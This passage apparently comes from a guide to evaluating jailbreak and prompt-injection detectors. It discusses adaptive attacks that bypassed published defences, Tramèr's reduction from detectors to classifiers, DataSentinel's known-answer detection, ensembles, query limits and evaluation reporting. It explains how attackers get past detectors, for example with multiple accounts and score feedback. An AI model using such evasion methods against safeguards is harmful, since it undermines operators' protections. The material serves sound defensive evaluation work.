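The samples for the 27 versions may also have been small. Of the 19 detection rates below 100%, 16 match a whole number of prompts out of 21, which would be unlikely if each version had 500 jailbreaks. If the 76% in the table means 16 of 21, its 95% confidence interval is about 53% to 92%.

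Defences have often performed much worse in outside tests than in their designers' own. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed most of twelve recent defences in over 90% of attempts, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. MTK, a newer detector, was not among them. Nasr and colleagues also consider gradient-based attacks, the kind used to test MTK, still unreliable against language models, so a detector that resists them may fail against other methods. MTK's designers accept that future attacks could invalidate its central assumption.

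### Why a robust detector would be surprising

It is sometimes possible to judge a robustness claim without running an attack. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, considers classifiers that can either label an input or reject it as adversarial. Such a detector is robust at distance ε around an input if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects it or gives the correct label. Tramèr proved that anyone with such a detector can build an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust at distance ε/2. The classifier works as follows:

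1. It runs the detector on the altered input and returns the label if there is one.
2. If the detector rejects the input, it searches everything within ε/2 of that input for something the detector accepts, and returns that label.

The search always succeeds, because the original input is within ε/2 of the altered input and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is also within ε/2 of the altered input, so it is within ε of the original. Within that distance, the detector never gives a wrong label.

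Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. It takes three errors to turn one into the other, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. The receiver can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message.

The search in step 2 is usually far too slow to use. A 20-word text with ten possible replacements for each word has about 1.6 billion versions with exactly five words changed. However, the classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data, not computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. A detector is therefore suspect if it implies a far better classifier than anyone has built.

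One image detector had a claimed accuracy of 75% under attack at a distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Of the 14 published image detectors that Tramèr checked, 12 implied classifiers better than the best known ones, including the 2017 detector by Grosse and colleagues. This happened mainly because most of the tests had used only fixed attacks.

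### What carries over to text

For attacks that change a few words to fool a text classifier, the number of changed words is a valid distance and the proof still works. But changing one word can change the correct label. Replacing "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" turns a negative review into a positive one. No detector can be robust to one-word changes around both reviews, because it must label the second review positive, but doing so would count as being fooled by a one-word change to the first.

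A distance based on meaning could avoid this problem, but the proof requires distances that obey the triangle inequality, under which a direct route is never longer than a detour. Cosine distance, which GPS uses to compare embeddings, doesn't obey it. If three vectors point at 0°, 45° and 90°, the distance from the first to the last is 1, but the distance through the middle vector is only about 0.59.

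The theorem fits jailbreaks even less well. The attacker can write an entirely new prompt, so there is no nearby original input, no limit on the changes and no class label to recover. Tramèr's result doesn't prove that detecting jailbreaks is hard, but his finding about fixed attacks is still relevant because many tests of jailbreak detectors use them too.

### Training against an adaptive opponent

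A defender can train a detector against an adaptive attacker. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) does this for prompt injections. Its detector builds on known-answer detection, which prompts a language model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text that follows. If the reply doesn't contain the key, the text has probably diverted the model, so the detector flags it.

Liu and colleagues trained the detector's model to be more easily diverted by injections but still repeat the key when the text was clean. In each of three training rounds, a simulated attacker adapted its injections to the current detector, and the team then trained the model on those injections.

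They tested the detector with an attacker who knew everything except the key. The attacks tried to make an application perform sentiment analysis instead of its assigned task. The table gives the TPR under the strongest type of attack:

| Assigned task | Known-answer detection | Trained without opponent | DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding duplicate sentences | 82% | 57% | 100% |
| Correcting grammar | 71% | 69% | 97% |
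| Detecting hate speech | 66% | 76% | 94% |
| Logical inference | 73% | 84% | 100% |
| Detecting spam | 47% | 72% | 99% |
| Summarising | 61% | 73% | 96% |
| Sentiment analysis | 7% | 4% | 13% |

Without the last row, the averages are 67%, 72% and 98%. Training without an opponent helped only a little, even though it ran for twice as many steps as DataSentinel's training. In the last row, the attacker's task is the same as the assigned one, so the attack doesn't need an instruction and can change the answer by altering the data, as with the misspelling in the film review. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks are notoriously hard to detect.

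DataSentinel flagged one of 700 clean texts. An ordinary classifier trained against a similar opponent had false positive rates between 30% and 72%, depending on the task, so training against an opponent doesn't by itself explain DataSentinel's performance.

The adaptive attack in this test ran for only 50 steps, compared with 500 in a standard GCG run. Nasr and colleagues later attacked DataSentinel using sentiment analysis and spam detection as the tasks. They bypassed it in every case, and the model performed the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have with no defence. *DataSentinel* had reported missing 1% of attacks that replaced spam detection with sentiment analysis. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) describes a structural weakness in known-answer detection that fine-tuning and adversarial training can't easily fix.

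Training against an opponent probably helps against attacks similar to the opponent's, but it gives much less assurance against an attacker who uses a different method or tries harder.

### Combining independent signals

Suppose three detectors each miss 30% of attacks. If their misses are independent, only 0.3³, or 2.7%, of attacks get past all three. An attacker sending random attacks would need about 37 attempts on average to get one past all three, compared with about three for a single detector. But an attacker who knows the detectors can search for texts that all three miss instead of choosing attacks at random.

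*Beyond Pattern Matching* provides some evidence for combining detectors. One component of its system, which compares inputs with the wording of known attacks, caught 19 of 20 attacks before the attacker adapted them and none afterwards. Another, which looks for changes in writing style, caught every attack before adaptation and none afterwards. The full system still caught all 20 of the attacks adapted to the style component, and it caught 14 when its semantic classifier was removed.

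This was an easy test for the full system because the attacks targeted only one component. A better test would adapt the attacks to the whole system. The sample is also tiny, since 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 86%. In addition, the developer was testing his own tool.

Nasr and colleagues found that their adaptive attacks still worked against several detectors combined. Each added detector gives the attacker another condition to satisfy, but how much harder this makes the attack depends on the detectors. Each one also adds false alarms.

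### Limiting queries and hiding scores

An attacker who can't run a copy of the detector has to learn about it by sending queries. A visible score makes this easier, because it shows whether a change helped even if the detector still flags the text. An operator can hide the score and return only the final decision or the model's reply.

Keeping a defence secret seems to help somewhat. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on MELON, a defence that runs the model twice and compares its actions, succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge. Their automated tests of stand-alone detectors gave the attacker the scores, so those results don't show how much hiding the scores would help. However, human testers got past every defence in the study, even with limited information and feedback.

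Some detectors are also open models, which an attacker can download and study without sending the operator any queries.

Query limits work best against automated attacks. A standard GCG run evaluates the target model 256,000 times to produce one suffix, which is more than most services would allow one customer. People who write prompts by hand need far fewer attempts.

An operator can also suspend accounts that trigger the detector. In the MTK test on Llama-2, TPR was 76% and evasion success was 17%. If attempts were independent, an attacker with ten tries would succeed at least once 84% of the time. Suspending the account at the first flag would reduce this to about 19%, because each attempt is over four times as likely to trigger a flag as to succeed unnoticed. An attacker with five accounts, however, would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

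This rule needs a very low FPR, because at 5% about 64% of ordinary users would lose their accounts within 20 queries. *Beyond Pattern Matching* is less strict and keeps a running average of the scores from each source. In one test, ten inputs just below the threshold made the system block a later, less suspicious input from the same source. The test confirmed that the mechanism works but didn't measure how many benign users, probably including security staff, it would affect.

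### Raising the attacker's cost

A detector can be useful without stopping every attack. If attempts are independent and each evades the detector with probability e, an attacker needs an average of 1/e attempts per success. Reducing e from 90% to 17% raises that average from 1.1 attempts to about six, which may be enough to discourage a casual attacker. The reduction matters less if attackers can reuse or share a successful prompt, because it only has to be found once.

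Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't secure in the way that cryptography is if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. They tested whether each defence works, so their results don't establish how much harder each one makes an attack. They still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

### Reporting an adaptive evaluation

A reader needs to know what the attacker knew, how much effort the attack took, how many benign texts the detector flagged and whether the attacks still worked. The MTK and DataSentinel papers both provide most of this information:

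| | MTK | DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Full access to the model and detector | The same, except for the secret key |
| Effort | 1,000 steps for each of 27 versions on Llama-2 | 50 steps, plus two handwritten attacks |
| False positive rate | 5% on Llama-2, 4% on Vicuna | One of 700 clean texts |
| Attack success | 72% on Llama-2, 88% on Vicuna | 75% to 100%, as a score on the attacker's task |

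An evaluation is most informative when it reports evasion success at several levels of attacker effort. If success is 5% after 50 steps, 15% after 500 and 30% after 1,000, the attack was still improving when the test stopped, so 30% is not an upper limit. Evaluators should also report the result for the best version of the attack rather than an average over all versions.

The false positive rate has to stay fixed during the attack, because a detector that flags everything would catch every adaptive attack. In the DataSentinel tests, Prompt Guard caught every injection from one optimised, non-adaptive attack, but it also flagged between 60% and 100% of clean texts, depending on the task. The rate should also be low enough for practical use. The MTK paper gives adaptive results only at a false positive rate of about 5%, although MTK caught noticeably fewer ordinary GCG prompts at 1%.

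Attack success matters because changing a prompt to evade a detector can also stop the prompt from working. Automated judges can misjudge whether an attack worked, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. They also recommend that designers try to break their own defences manually and make them easy for others to test. In a comparison on selected scenarios and defences, their automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while participants in a public competition collectively succeeded in all of them.
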